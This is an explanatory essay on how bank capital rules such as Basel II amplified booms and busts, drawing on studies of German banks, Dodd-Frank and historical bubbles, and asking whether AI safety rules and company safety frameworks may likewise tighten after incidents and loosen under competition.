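# Pro-cyclical regulation: what bank rules suggest about AI safety rules that tighten after incidents and loosen under competition

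## What it means for a safety rule to follow the cycle

Pro-cyclical regulation loosens while an industry booms and tightens after a bust, which amplifies the cycle. Countercyclical regulation tightens in good times, when risks are building up, and eases in bad ones. Both terms come from banking. The legal scholar McDonnell (2013) argues in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles* that financial rules should be countercyclical but tend to be pro-cyclical in practice.

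AI safety rules may follow a similar pattern, tightening after something visibly goes wrong and loosening when a rival company or country seems to be pulling ahead. Governments and AI companies have written many of these rules in a few years and have already rewritten some. Whether the comparison with banking is useful depends on how bank capital rules work.

### What capital is and why regulators require it

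A bank funds its loans mostly with money it owes to depositors, bondholders and other banks. The rest is its capital, which belongs to the bank's owners and consists mainly of retained profits and money raised by selling shares. When a borrower defaults, the bank's assets shrink but its debts do not, so the loss falls on capital. Once losses exceed capital, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

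Farag, Harland and Nixon, in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 central bank primer, warn against thinking of capital as money "set aside". Capital is a source of funding, and the bank has normally lent it out with its other funds. The phrase still appears, though, in *What is capital?*, a Bank of England page for the general public.

Without regulation, banks would fund too little of their lending with their owners' money. Governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue failing banks, so depositors and other lenders worry less about the risks a bank takes. This keeps borrowing cheap for banks and means taxpayers may bear part of the loss. A capital requirement shifts that loss back to the owners. *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation* (Hanson, Kashyap and Stein, 2010) shows how a regulator might set the requirement. If a regulator inspects a bank once a quarter, and there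 is a 99.5% chance that the bank's assets lose no more than 6% of their value in that time, then capital worth 6% of assets keeps the chance of failure between inspections down to 0.5%.

Actual requirements give each asset a risk weight, so that riskier assets count for more. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements*, government bonds count at 0% of their value, most first mortgages at 50% and most loans to companies at 100%. The capital requirement is the minimum share of this weighted total that owners' money must fund.

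The international standards behind these numbers come from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that central bank governors set up in 1974 after the German bank Herstatt failed. The Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee* covers three accords. Basel I, in 1988, set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets. Basel II, in 2004, made the requirement more sensitive to risk, partly by letting banks supply their own risk estimates. Basel III, issued in 2010 after the global financial crisis, raised the quantity and quality of capital required. It also added a leverage ratio that ignores risk weights and buffers above the minimum, including a countercyclical buffer. National regulators write the standards into their own rules, with variations.

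### A loss of 3

Suppose a bank has 100 in company loans, all at a risk weight of 100%. It funds them with 92 in deposits and other debt and 8 in capital, so it exactly meets an 8% capital requirement. Then loans worth 3 go bad.

| | Loans | Deposits and other debt | Capital | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 92 | 8 | 8% |
| After the loss | 97 | 92 | 5 | 5.2% |
| If the bank raises 3 of new capital and lends it | 100 | 92 | 8 | 8% |
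| If the bank cuts its loans instead | 62.5 | 57.5 | 5 | 8% |

Both remedies satisfy the regulator, but they affect the bank's customers very differently. At 8%, the remaining 5 of capital supports only 62.5 of loans, so a bank that raises no new capital must cut lending by 34.5, more than eleven times its loss.

Banks in trouble still tend to choose the second remedy. As Hanson and colleagues explain, creditors have first claim on a bank's assets, so when they expect losses, much of the value of any new capital goes to covering those losses. Shareholders see little reason to pay for that. Investors may also take a share issue as a sign that managers think the stock is overpriced.

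If a single bank loses money and shrinks, it does little harm because healthier banks take on its customers. When many banks lose money at once, too few healthy banks remain to do this, so credit becomes more expensive and companies cut investment and jobs. Banks that shrink by selling securities also push down the prices of those securities. This discourages lending further, because a bank has little reason to make a new loan at a much lower return when it can buy a distressed security cheap enough to return 20%.

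The requirement stayed at 8% throughout. Kashyap, Rajan and Stein (2008) compare a constant requirement to a law that makes a homeowner keep savings against storm damage but forbids him to spend them when the storm arrives, so he has to sell the damaged house and move somewhere smaller. The obvious alternative is to let the bank run at 5.2% for a while. This is the core of the countercyclical idea, which is to require more capital beforehand so that a bank can use some of it when losses come.

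### Why the losses arrive together

*Policies for Macrofinancial Stability* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and colleagues, 2012) describes how credit rises and falls in cycles. In an upturn, better prospects make borrowers look safer and raise the value of the property they pledge as collateral. Banks lend more, sometimes on easier terms, and the extra credit pushes up collateral values again. The process reverses in a downturn. Capital rules amplify the swings in both directions. In a good year, the example bank can lend another 12.5 for each 1 of profit it keeps.

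Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found 175 credit booms, episodes in which credit grew far faster than output, in a sample of 170 countries with data going back to the 1960s at the earliest. The median boom lasted three years, and about one in three led to a banking crisis within three years of its end. But in about 40% of the booms, the ratio of credit to output seems to have settled at a permanently higher level, which can be good for growth, so a government that lets a boom run is not obviously being foolish.

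Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, used data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and found that when credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly over three years, the chance of a crisis in the next three was about 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times. They conclude that policymakers should act on such signals and usually have time to. That seems right in terms of expected cost, but it is awkward to campaign on, because even at 40% the more likely outcome is that no crisis comes within the three years and the person who called for restraint looks wrong.

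### Two causes of pro-cyclical rules

Writers on banking apply the word "pro-cyclical" to several things. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, uses it for the feedbacks through which finance amplifies swings in the economy. The Congressional Research Service uses it for the amount of capital banks have, which falls as losses mount. The narrower question here is whether the requirement itself, or how strictly supervisors apply it, moves with the cycle. This can happen for two separate reasons.

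One way a rule can follow the cycle is through its arithmetic. Basel II used a formula to set required capital from estimates of how risky a bank's loans were, and such estimates rise in a recession. If the average risk weight in the example rises from 100% to 125%, the bank needs 10 of capital for every 100 of loans, and its remaining 5 supports only 50 of lending, down from 62.5. If a boom had instead lowered the weight to 80%, the original 8 of capital would have supported 125 of lending. In both cases, the requirement changes without an official's decision or a change to the rule's text. Kashyap and Stein (2004), in *Cyclical implications of the Basel II capital standards*, examined the proposal before it took effect and found that such swings could be substantial.

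The other cause is political. Legislators and supervisors change the rules, or how they enforce them, as the public mood changes. McDonnell attributes this partly to public attention. In ordinary times few people outside the industry follow bank regulation, and this inattention favours well-organised interest groups. After a crash the public starts to care, and politicians want to show that they have responded. McDonnell also points to availability bias, the tendency to give recent and vivid events too much weight. During a long boom, regulators and judges are as prone as investors to forget the last crisis.

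Much of this movement happens without any change to the written law. *Regulatory Cycles*, the economist Dagher's review of ten famous financial booms and busts, counts softer enforcement of existing law as loosening, along with new laws that relax the rules. In the episodes with reliable figures, the funding or staffing of supervisory agencies fell during the boom and jumped after the crisis. Dagher chose the episodes because they ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often governments relax supervision without a disaster following. They do show that someone who looked only at the rules would miss part of the cycle.

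A bust makes political tightening likely but not certain, whereas a formula responds regardless of who is in office. After Japan's crash in the early 1990s, Dagher notes, a political crisis led to years in which supervisors were lenient with troubled banks, and reform waited until the end of the decade.

The remedies therefore differ. Regulators can repair a flawed formula by rewriting it, but that doesn't make the next officials less willing to rewrite it again. Since 2025, American regulators led by Trump appointees have been loosening capital rules in both of the ways available to them, by lowering the required ratio and by changing how banks calculate the risk-weighted assets to which a ratio applies. The second method is easy to overlook because it leaves the headline percentage unchanged. The regulators estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service, that the final and proposed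 rules together would cut required core capital by 6% at the largest banks and by 7.9% at banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets.

### Carrying the idea over to AI

AI safety rules come from more sources than bank capital rules do. Legislatures pass statutes, presidents issue executive orders, and regulators decide in practice what to demand and whom to pursue. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also write rules for themselves. Their frontier safety frameworks set out the safeguards they will apply as their models reach dangerous capabilities. A framework is weaker than a statute because the company that wrote it can usually rewrite it. Frameworks still belong in the comparison because companies make many decisions about safeguards themselves.

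Loosening can mean repeal, delay, narrower scope or weaker enforcement, and all four have happened in banking. For example, Congress repealed the separation of commercial and investment banking in 1999, and in 2018 it reduced the number of banks subject to the stricter regime for large ones. Tightening can mean new duties, earlier dates, wider scope or stronger enforcement. An AI company loosens its safety framework when it drops a commitment, raises the level of capability at which a safeguard applies, or invokes a competitor clause, which lets it adjust its safeguards to what rival developers do.

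The sensible baseline for judging whether a rule has tightened or loosened is the rule in force. In 2023 American regulators proposed capital rules that would have raised the core equity requirement of the largest banks by 19%. They never finalized the rules, and the 2026 version would raise the requirement by 1.2%. This is a much smaller increase than first proposed but, taken alone, still slightly tightens the law in force. An AI bill that fails has not loosened anything, although its failure may be useful evidence about the politics. Postponing a duty that a legislature has already enacted does count as loosening, because companies get more time to comply than the law originally allowed.

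The AI counterpart of a credit boom is a competitive boom, a period in which developers release more capable models in quick succession and attract heavy investment, while companies and governments fear falling behind. A competitive boom is harder to define precisely than a credit boom because there is no agreed way to measure it. Economists can compare credit with output, even if they disagree about thresholds, but a competitive boom could plausibly be measured in several ways, for example by spending, computing power or the interval between releases.

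The AI race also need not end when something goes wrong. A financial crisis usually ends the boom that produced it, so the pressure to deregulate fades just as the demand for regulation peaks. An AI incident, a publicly known event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it, may frighten the public without changing the race. Safety rules would then face pressure to tighten and to loosen at the same time, and might not follow a cycle of tightening and then loosening.

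With those definitions, the claim is that AI safety rules tighten after visible harm and relax under competitive pressure. In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech, who teaches financial law at the London School of Economics, thinks the resemblance to finance is already plain. Paech points to the European Union's agreement in May 2026 to postpone the AI Act's toughest obligations, some of them until 2028, and to Washington's move towards lighter regulation, and sums up the mood as "tighten, then loosen". Both events are in the direction that the second half of the claim predicts, but they do not establish the cause. A legislature may delay a law because it fears losing ground to competitors, because the law was badly drafted, or because an election changed who was in charge, and only the first of these is competitive pressure. The first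 half of the claim needs separate evidence of incidents that came before new rules and plausibly prompted them.

Tight capital rules amplify a bust because they cut lending when the economy most needs it. A strict AI rule adopted after an incident may be a poor rule, but it does not obviously make the next incident more likely. If AI rules amplify anything, they are more likely to do so when they are loosened, because loosening removes safeguards while capabilities are advancing fastest.

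So far, only the political cause has an obvious counterpart in AI. Nothing in AI regulation yet works like the Basel II formula, which tightens or loosens a requirement as its estimate of risk changes. Frontier safety frameworks come closest, because they tie safeguards to measured capabilities. But capabilities rise during a boom, so a framework that a company applied as written would tighten when a bank's formula loosens. A rule that measured risk by the number of recent incidents would behave much more like Basel II, because it would loosen whenever there were few incidents.

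## How bank capital rules amplified booms and busts

Under Basel II, a recession both shrank a bank's capital and raised the amount it was required to hold. Kashyap and Stein separate the two effects with a simple example.

A bank has 100 in loans and 8 in capital, the minimum it is required to hold. In a recession, borrowers default on 10 of the 100. The bank recovers 55% of that money, so it loses 4.5 and has 3.5 of capital left. The borrowers who owe the other 90 now look weaker, so under Basel II the capital required against their loans rises from 8% to 10%.

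| | Flat requirement (Basel I) | Risk-based requirement (Basel II) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital left after the losses | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Capital required for the remaining 90 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| Shortfall | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Loans that 3.5 of capital can support | 43.75 | 35 |

About two-thirds of the Basel II shortfall comes from the losses, and the bank would have faced that part under the older rule too. The remaining 1.8 comes entirely from loans that have not defaulted.

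If the bank cannot raise capital cheaply, it stops renewing some loans and turns away new applicants. Companies that were counting on those loans spend less, and some default, as do some of their suppliers. The bank's models then rate the remaining borrowers as riskier. Required capital rises again while new losses reduce the bank's existing capital, and lending falls further.

Two things can limit the damage from this loop. Companies have fewer projects worth funding in a recession, so part of the fall in lending does no harm. A wave of defaults also removes the weakest borrowers from a bank's books, which can make the average remaining loan safer. But Kashyap and Stein conclude from earlier research that capital generally becomes scarcer in recessions, relative to the good loans banks could make. In one of the studies they rely on, Peek and Rosengren found that the New England banks that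 lost the most capital in the 1990–91 recession cut lending the most.

In a boom the process reverses. Few borrowers default, so banks make profits that add to their capital. Banks also lower their estimates of default risk, which reduces the capital they must hold against each loan. Both changes let them lend more. Easy credit then lets weak companies refinance debts they could not otherwise repay, which keeps defaults low and makes the loans look even safer.

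There is less evidence that capital rules amplified booms than that they amplified busts. A bank that is short of capital in a bust has to fix the shortfall, but a bank with spare capital in a boom doesn't have to lend more. It can keep the capital or pay it out to shareholders. The main studies also measure downturns. Basel II can't have done much to inflate the credit boom before the 2008 crisis because it took effect too late; German banks, for example, began using it only in 2007.

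### The formula

Basel I required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of almost every company loan, however safe the borrower. Banks responded by moving their safest loans off their books and keeping the riskier ones. *Procyclicality in Basel II* (Gordy and Howells, 2004) says this left reported capital ratios almost meaningless as a guide to a large bank's safety. Gordy and Howells both worked at the US Federal Reserve Board, and their paper is a careful defence of Basel II, which followed Basel I.

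Under Basel II, the risk estimates of banks with approved models became primary inputs to the capital calculation, as the Basel Committee explained in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). For a loan to a company, leaving out an adjustment for the loan's maturity, the formula is:

K = LGD × {N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)] − PD}

- K is the capital required, as a share of the amount lent.
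- PD, the probability of default, is the chance that the borrower defaults within a year.
- LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults.
- R is a correlation that measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together with the economy.
- N is the cumulative standard normal distribution, which converts a point on the bell curve into the probability of a result below that point.
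- G is the inverse of N and converts a probability back into a point on the bell curve.
- 0.999 is the target, a 99.9% chance that the bank's capital covers its losses over a year.

The formula comes from a model in which a borrower's financial health depends partly on the whole economy and partly on factors specific to that borrower, who defaults if it deteriorates far enough. The expression N[…] gives the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. Subtracting PD removes the defaults expected in an average year, which banks should cover from interest income and provisions.

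The regulators also set the formula for R, which declines from 24% for the safest companies towards 12% for the riskiest. It is very nearly R = 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) + 0.24 × e^(−50 × PD). The table below shows a loan as its default probability rises from 1% to 3%. It uses an LGD of 45%, the standard value for banks that estimated only the probability of default.

| | PD of 1% | PD of 3% |
|---|---|---|
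| R | 0.193 | 0.147 |
| Share of borrowers defaulting in the one-in-a-thousand year | 14.0% | 22.5% |
| That share minus PD | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| K, after multiplying by 45% | 5.86% | 8.79% |
| Loans that 5.86 of capital can support | 100 | 67 |

When the default probability of a bank's loans rises from 1% to 3%, the same capital supports a third less lending, even before the bank has lost anything. If the probability falls back to 1%, a bank with 8.79 of capital behind 100 of loans can increase its lending to 150.

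Tripling the default probability (PD) raises K by only half, partly because R falls as PD rises. If R had stayed at 0.193, K would have reached 11.2%, almost double its starting value. Gordy and Howells think the declining R may have appealed to regulators partly because it moderated these swings.

### Rating a borrower for today or for the whole cycle

The capital requirement (K) swings more when banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD) swing more. A point-in-time rating reflects the chance that a borrower will default over the next year, given current conditions. A through-the-cycle rating tries to exclude the business cycle, for example by judging whether the borrower would survive a fixed recession scenario.

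Suppose a company's chance of default is 1% in good years, 3% in bad years and 2% on average. A bank that uses the current chance of default (a "point-in-time" rating) needs capital of 5.9% of the loan in good years and 8.8% in bad ones. A bank that always uses the 2% average needs 7.7% every year.

Basel II required banks to base the probability of default (PD) for each rating grade on a long-run average of default rates. This fixed the PD for each grade, but borrowers could still change grades, so it did not amount to through-the-cycle rating. If a bank moved borrowers into worse grades during a recession, its required capital still rose.

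Kashyap and Stein estimated how much required capital would have risen between December 1998 and December 2002, a period of sharp slowdowns in the United States and Europe, if a draft of the Basel II formula had been in force. They took default probabilities from the credit ratings of Standard & Poor's, which tries to keep its ratings from moving with the business cycle, and from a model by the consulting firm KMV, which uses share prices and so reacts faster to news. They followed a fixed set of borrowers and removed those that defaulted, to isolate the increase that came from downgrades.

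| Borrowers' rating in 1998 | Rise in required capital, agency ratings | Rise in required capital, KMV model |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 44% | 83% |
| Below investment grade | 43% | 3% |

For safe borrowers, the point-in-time model produced nearly twice the swing that the agency ratings did. The agency ratings still moved a good deal, despite the agencies' stated aim. The figure for riskier companies was only 3% because the KMV model already gave them an average capital requirement of 15.6% in 1998, and borrowers with such poor ratings cannot fall much further without defaulting. Safe borrowers have further to fall, so a bank that lends to them can face a larger proportional swing than one that lends to riskier companies.

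Other researchers using agency ratings had found smaller increases, of around 15% to 20%. Kashyap and Stein suspect that much of the gap comes from companies that vanish from the data. Of the 3,599 rated companies in their 1998 sample, 542 had disappeared by 2002 without a recorded default, and these were probably doing worse than average. When Kashyap and Stein used only companies present throughout, their estimate for all borrowers fell from 31% to 20%. They think Basel II might, "very loosely speaking", almost double the pressure that recessions already put on bank capital.

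Gordy and Howells think that simulating a fixed set of borrowers exaggerates the problem, because real banks change whom they lend to. Required capital on Deutsche Bank's actual loans to German companies rose only about a quarter as much as it did for the fixed set of German companies in the KMV simulation. Kashyap and Stein had anticipated this objection, arguing that a bank's loans may look stable only because it has cut off its riskier customers, which is what should worry a policymaker. Gordy and Howells reply that banks already tightened their lending standards in recessions under Basel I, when the capital requirement left large banks largely unconstrained, so the new formula should not be blamed for the tightening.

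Gordy and Howells simulated 20 banks over 100 years. When banks made new loans to the same mix of borrowers as those remaining on their books, the capital needed to meet the 99.9% target had a standard deviation of 2.24 percentage points. When banks partly tightened their standards after a bad year, which they consider more realistic, it was 1.12 points. This is a fair reason to think the rule adds less to booms and busts, but it is less reassuring for borrowers, since it implies that banks pull back from weaker companies in recessions whatever the regulator does.

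### What banks' own buffers absorb

Most banks hold more capital than the minimum, and in principle they could build up this voluntary buffer in good years and run it down in bad ones. If they did so fully, the swings in the requirement would hardly matter.

Kashyap and Stein call this argument "fundamentally unsound", though they concede that it contains some truth. They expect a bank to choose a buffer that will leave it no shorter of capital than it is today if things go as expected, but a recession is, almost by definition, worse than expected. They compare the bank to a person with sensible savings who still has to spend less after a serious illness.

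Gordy and Howells, by contrast, suggest that capital requirements often aren't what limits lending. Further losses do more damage as a bank's capital nears the regulatory minimum, so a prudent bank should plan for a worse-than-expected recession, not just the average outcome. Large banks also typically aim for at least a 99.95% chance of staying solvent, which by itself would put their capital 15% to 20% above the regulatory level.

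Repullo and Suarez (2013), in *The Procyclical Effects of Bank Capital Regulation*, try to quantify how much capital rules amplify booms and busts. In their model, the economy switches at random between expansion and recession, and loans default more often in recessions. Each company borrows for two periods. It can choose any bank for the first loan but then depends on that bank for the second, because other banks know too little about it. A bank whose customers are on their second loan cannot issue new shares, so it has to decide beforehand how much spare capital to hold.

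In the model, which is fitted to American data from before the 2007 crisis, banks under Basel II choose buffers of up to 3.8% in expansions, which is large compared with a typical requirement. Yet credit to companies that depend on their existing bank still falls by 12.6% on average when a recession arrives. Banks hold bigger buffers under Basel II than under Basel I because they know the requirement will rise, but credit still swings more. One reason the buffers are too small is that a bank weighs the cost of spare capital against its own lost profits, without counting the harm to customers it turns away.

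In the model, the whole credit squeeze falls on companies in the middle of a lending relationship, because new borrowers deal with banks that face no shortage of capital. The 12.6% is therefore not a forecast for total lending. It also depends on the assumption that these companies' banks cannot issue shares at all.

Repullo and Suarez weigh bank failures against lost credit and find that Basel II is better than Basel I unless a bank failure costs society very little. Bank failures are most likely in recessions, and a requirement that rises in recessions is better at preventing them. If failures are very costly, as the 2008 crisis suggests, the best requirement is higher than Basel II's and varies less over the cycle. If failures do little damage, the best requirement is lower and varies more. A country with a very large banking sector should therefore have higher and steadier requirements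 than a country whose banks could fail without much damage. High capital in all years gives safety without a sudden squeeze on credit, but banks have to bear its cost in good years too.

### German banks after Lehman Brothers failed

Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel (2016), in *Procyclical Capital Regulation and Lending*, used the slow introduction of Basel II in Germany to study how capital rules affected bank lending. Models and simulations cannot show what banks actually did, and a simple comparison of lending before and during a recession cannot isolate the effect of the rules, because companies want to borrow less in a recession and some banks are in worse shape than others. Using the slow introduction allowed the study to avoid both problems.

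German banks could keep a fixed risk weight for company loans or apply to use their own models. Those that chose models moved their loans over in stages, so they still had some loans under fixed weights when the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 and the outlook for German companies suddenly worsened. The shock raised required capital only for the loans under models.

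Many companies borrowed from several banks, so the same company could have a model-based loan at one bank and a fixed-weight loan at another. The fixed-weight loans served as the comparison group. Because both loans went to the same company, a fall in its demand for credit could not explain a difference between them. Both banks had also adopted models for part of their business, and Behn and colleagues adjusted for changes in each bank's overall lending.

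Required capital on the model-based loans rose by about 0.5 percentage points. Banks then cut these loans by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than fixed-weight loans to the same company.

Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel's 2013 working paper, *Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending*, describes the method in more detail, though some of its estimates differ slightly from the published ones. It uses German central bank records of 182,966 loans, all above €1.5 million. The key comparison covers 7,159 companies that had both kinds of loan from different model-using banks.

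Banks had little chance to choose which loans to put under models with a crisis in mind, because they had agreed the order with the regulator in 2006 and had to move whole business areas at a time, not single loans. If the crisis had simply hit the banks that adopted models harder, they should also have cut their fixed-weight loans more than other banks did. Behn and colleagues found no such difference once they allowed for characteristics such as size and capital.

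The working paper also found that, among the banks using models, those with below-median capital before the crisis cut their model-based loans by 2.9% more than the better-capitalised ones. So larger capital buffers softened the effect, as Gordy and Howells would expect, but many banks did not have them when the shock came.

Companies also could not easily borrow elsewhere. Total borrowing fell by about 5% to 10% more for companies with only model-based loans than for those with only fixed-weight loans. The effect is larger for companies than for single loans because banks cut their largest loans the most, where each cut freed the most capital.

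The average risk weight on model-based loans rose until mid-2009 and then fell back. It fell because banks had shed the loans whose risk weights rose most. When Behn and colleagues recalculated the average with loan amounts frozen at their pre-shock level, it kept rising. This supports Kashyap and Stein in the dispute over fixed and changing portfolios, since they said a changing portfolio would conceal such a rise.

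Even after the increase, the models required less capital than the fixed approach. The average risk weight on loans from model-using banks was 43.7% at the start of 2008 and rose by 6.7 points over the crisis. The fixed weight was 100%. Adopting the models had loosened the requirement shortly before the bust. Banks had already adjusted to the lower requirement, so the increase hurt even though the level was still low.

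This is the best evidence that the formula changed lending, but it covers only one country, one sudden shock from abroad and models that rated borrowers point-in-time. It also measures the gap between two kinds of loan, not the total credit lost. If some banks shifted lending from model-based to fixed-weight loans, the gap overstates the loss. The average loan in the sample shrank by just under 4% over the crisis, so a gap of 2 to 4 points is not small.

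### Keeping the information and correcting the output

Kashyap and Stein object to holding the 99.9% target constant. Regulators want to prevent bank failures, but they also want banks to make worthwhile loans. When capital is scarce, it makes sense to accept a slightly higher risk of failure and slightly less lending. A constant target keeps the bank just as safe, so borrowers bear the whole adjustment.

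They propose a family of formulas with different targets, for example 99.9% in good times and 99.5% in a recession. Riskier loans would still need more capital than safer ones at any given time, but regulators would switch to the lower target when the whole economy weakened. In the earlier example, K would rise from 5.9% to about 6.1% instead of 8.8%, and the same capital would support about 5% less lending instead of a third less.

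Kashyap and Stein think regulators are more likely to go easy on failing banks if the rules don't provide for lower capital requirements in a recession, even though such a provision could give regulators an excuse to do so. If a rule is too rigid to survive a severe recession, regulators will relax it anyway, bank by bank and without limits, so it is better to set the size of the reduction in advance. Kashyap and Stein are less sure what should trigger the reduction. Economic growth is easy to measure but may be a poor guide to how scarce capital is, and a more sophisticated measure may be too hard to verify. One idea they raise is to auction certificates that let a bank fall short of its requirement by $1 million for a year. A high price would indicate that capital was scarce, and regulators could then issue more certificates.

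Gordy and Howells doubt that Basel II needs correcting, but they compare the points at which a regulator could intervene. Banks could smooth the inputs by rating borrowers through the cycle. In the simulation, this shrank the range of required capital from six percentage points to less than two. But changes in a bank's requirement then had almost no relation to changes in its risk, so investors could not tell from its accounts whether it was becoming riskier. Regulators could instead flatten the formula so that required capital rises less steeply with the probability of default. The formula would have to be flattened a lot to make much difference, and that would bring back the problem of Basel I, where banks had reason to get rid of safe loans and keep risky ones.

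They therefore prefer to leave the ratings and the formula alone and adjust the result. One way is to move the requirement only part of the way towards the formula's figure each year. If it closes a quarter of the remaining gap each year, the jump from 5.86% to 8.79% becomes a rise to 6.6% in the first year, 7.1% in the second and 7.6% in the third. Another is for the regulator to multiply every bank's figure by the same number, above one in good times and below one in bad times. The countercyclical buffer in Basel III also adjusts the formula's result, but by adding to it rather than multiplying it.

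In the simulation, the standard deviation of required capital was 0.90 percentage points without smoothing, 0.53 with gradual adjustment and 0.46 with the common multiplier. Because the adjustment is public, anyone can reverse it to recover the original figure.

Gradual adjustment lets a struggling bank take on a lot of risk before its capital requirement catches up. The multiplier avoids this, but a regulator has to judge the state of the economy and defend that judgement in public. The multiplier also works less well when local conditions differ from national ones. When Gordy and Howells weakened the link between each bank's market and the national economy, the standard deviation with the multiplier rose to 0.73, compared with 0.59 under gradual adjustment.

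The case for keeping the formula's information depends on that information being accurate. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied the same German reform and found that banks' internal estimates understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models had lower risk weights than loans under the fixed approach, but defaulted more often. A bank that estimates a borrower's default probability at 1% when it is really 2% needs capital of 5.9% instead of 7.7%, and smoothing the formula's output does not correct that error.

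## The view that loosening in good times does the damage

Better capital formulas would not stop legislators and supervisors from loosening the rules themselves. Some writers think this loosening in good times does most of the harm, because it lets banks take the risks that later make them fail. These writers mostly welcome the strict laws that follow a crash, but object that they don't last.

### Why strict laws wear down

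Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, uses the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled American financial regulation after the global crisis, to make this argument. Coffee, a Columbia law professor, starts from Mancur Olson's theory that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. Banks therefore lobby year after year, while investors and depositors mostly don't. A crisis makes people angry enough that an ambitious politician can gain by organising them, and a strong law passes. When the anger fades, the industry regains its advantage. Regulators implement the law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and eventually legislators repeal parts of it.

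Rules against systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure brings down others, have especially few defenders. Investors want protection from fraud, but limits on risky lending mean fewer loans and perhaps fewer jobs, so even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks.

Bankers' bonuses are the clearest example in Coffee's *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018) of a law weakening without being repealed. Dodd-Frank told regulators to discourage pay that rewarded reckless risk-taking. In 2011, the regulators proposed rules that covered top executives but largely let each big bank decide which other employees to include. They never adopted those rules or the revised version of 2016, and the first Trump administration then shelved the project.

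Coffee accepts that some loosening of the rules is reasonable. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act applied its stricter regime to banks with more than $50 billion in assets. That threshold was probably too low, but the $250 billion threshold Congress adopted in 2018 may be too high. Countrywide, the largest American subprime mortgage lender before the crisis, had assets between the two thresholds when Bank of America rescued it from near insolvency. Under the original threshold, regulators would have had to stress-test a lender of that size.

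The speed of the retreat varies widely. The main American financial laws of the 1930s survived for about half a century, but Dodd-Frank was being cut back within a few years. Coffee suggests that the 1929 crash produced more vivid villains, whose conduct matched the reforms better. Reform came more slowly in the European Union after 2008, and Coffee saw no comparable retreat there, perhaps because no single party or election can change the direction of EU policy. That protection has limits, since the EU has decided to postpone parts of its AI Act.

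Coffee's premise that only a catastrophe produces strong financial law is open to dispute. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) argues that many kinds of events prompt such laws, and that one determined sponsor then builds a temporary coalition, which sometimes breaks up while the bill is being debated. If that is right, reformers don't have to wait for a crash, although they would still need the ambitious politician Coffee describes.

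### How a boom weakens the rules

Coffee's industry wins because the public loses interest. Gerding, in *Law, Bubbles, and Financial Regulation* (2013), adds that a bubble itself weakens regulation, in five ways:

- Politicians come under pressure to support the boom, so they repeal rules, grant exemptions, enforce less or subsidise favoured investments.
- Companies break the law more often, because cheating pays at once and any penalty seems distant.
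- Companies work harder at restructuring their business to escape the rules.
- Some rules loosen on their own, as the Basel II formula could.
- Other rules, including capital requirements that favour particular assets, steer investors into the same assets.

Loosening rules encourages further loosening, because lenders can then supply more credit, which pushes up prices and makes the remaining rules look unnecessary. Gerding therefore sees getting officials to use their existing powers during booms as a bigger problem than giving them new ones.

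If booms cause deregulation, historians will find deregulation before most crashes whether or not it made them worse. Gerding thinks that deregulation also contributes to booms, which is plausible, but the order of events alone can't show how much of the damage came from loosening the rules.

### Ten booms and busts

Dagher started with a list of the ten biggest financial bubbles by the historians Kindleberger and Aliber. Dagher removed the Dutch tulip mania as too small and poorly documented, the French Mississippi bubble as too similar to the South Sea Bubble, and a sovereign debt crisis as a different kind of event. Dagher then split the list's group of 2000s bubbles and kept the United States, Ireland and Spain. To complete the ten, Dagher added the English crisis of 1825, partly to compare two successive crises in one country.

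Dagher calls a policy pro-cyclical if it helps credit and asset prices grow in a boom or restricts credit further in a bust. The definition therefore covers subsidies for borrowing as well as changes to rules and supervision.

| Episode | What governments did in the boom | What they did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| England, 1720 | Let the South Sea Company set its own terms for taking over public debt | Kept strict limits on new companies and restricted speculative trading |
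| England, 1825 | Repealed the limits on new companies | Reformed banking, including the Bank of England's monopoly |
| United States, 1929 | Widened banks' powers and tolerated their securities affiliates | Separated commercial from investment banking and created new regulators |
| Japan, early 1990s | Lifted controls while cutting supervisory staff | Created a new supervisor, after a long delay |
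| Sweden, early 1990s | Removed ceilings on lending and interest rates | Tightened oversight but kept liberalising |
| South Korea, 1997 | Turned 24 weak finance companies into merchant banks | Passed 13 financial reform bills |
| United States, 2000 | Made it harder for investors to sue for fraud | Passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on auditing and company accounts |
| Ireland, 2008 | Adopted "light-touch" regulation and gave tax breaks for property | Gave the central bank a more intrusive role |
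| United States, 2007–09 | Exempted derivatives from regulation and promoted riskier mortgages | Passed Dodd-Frank |
| Spain, 2008 | Left savings banks and land use to regional politicians | Moved the savings banks' business into new commercial banks |

### The Bubble Act and its repeal

The South Sea Company held a monopoly on British trade with South America but mainly dealt in government debt. It bribed politicians, many of whom also owned its shares. Its share price rose from £120 in January 1720 to about £550 in early June. The company worried that the many new speculative companies would draw investors away, so it pressed for the Bubble Act, which required new joint-stock companies to get Parliament's approval. Parliament passed the act that June. The prosecution of three rival companies then set off a panic that also hurt the South Sea Company, and by September its banker had failed.

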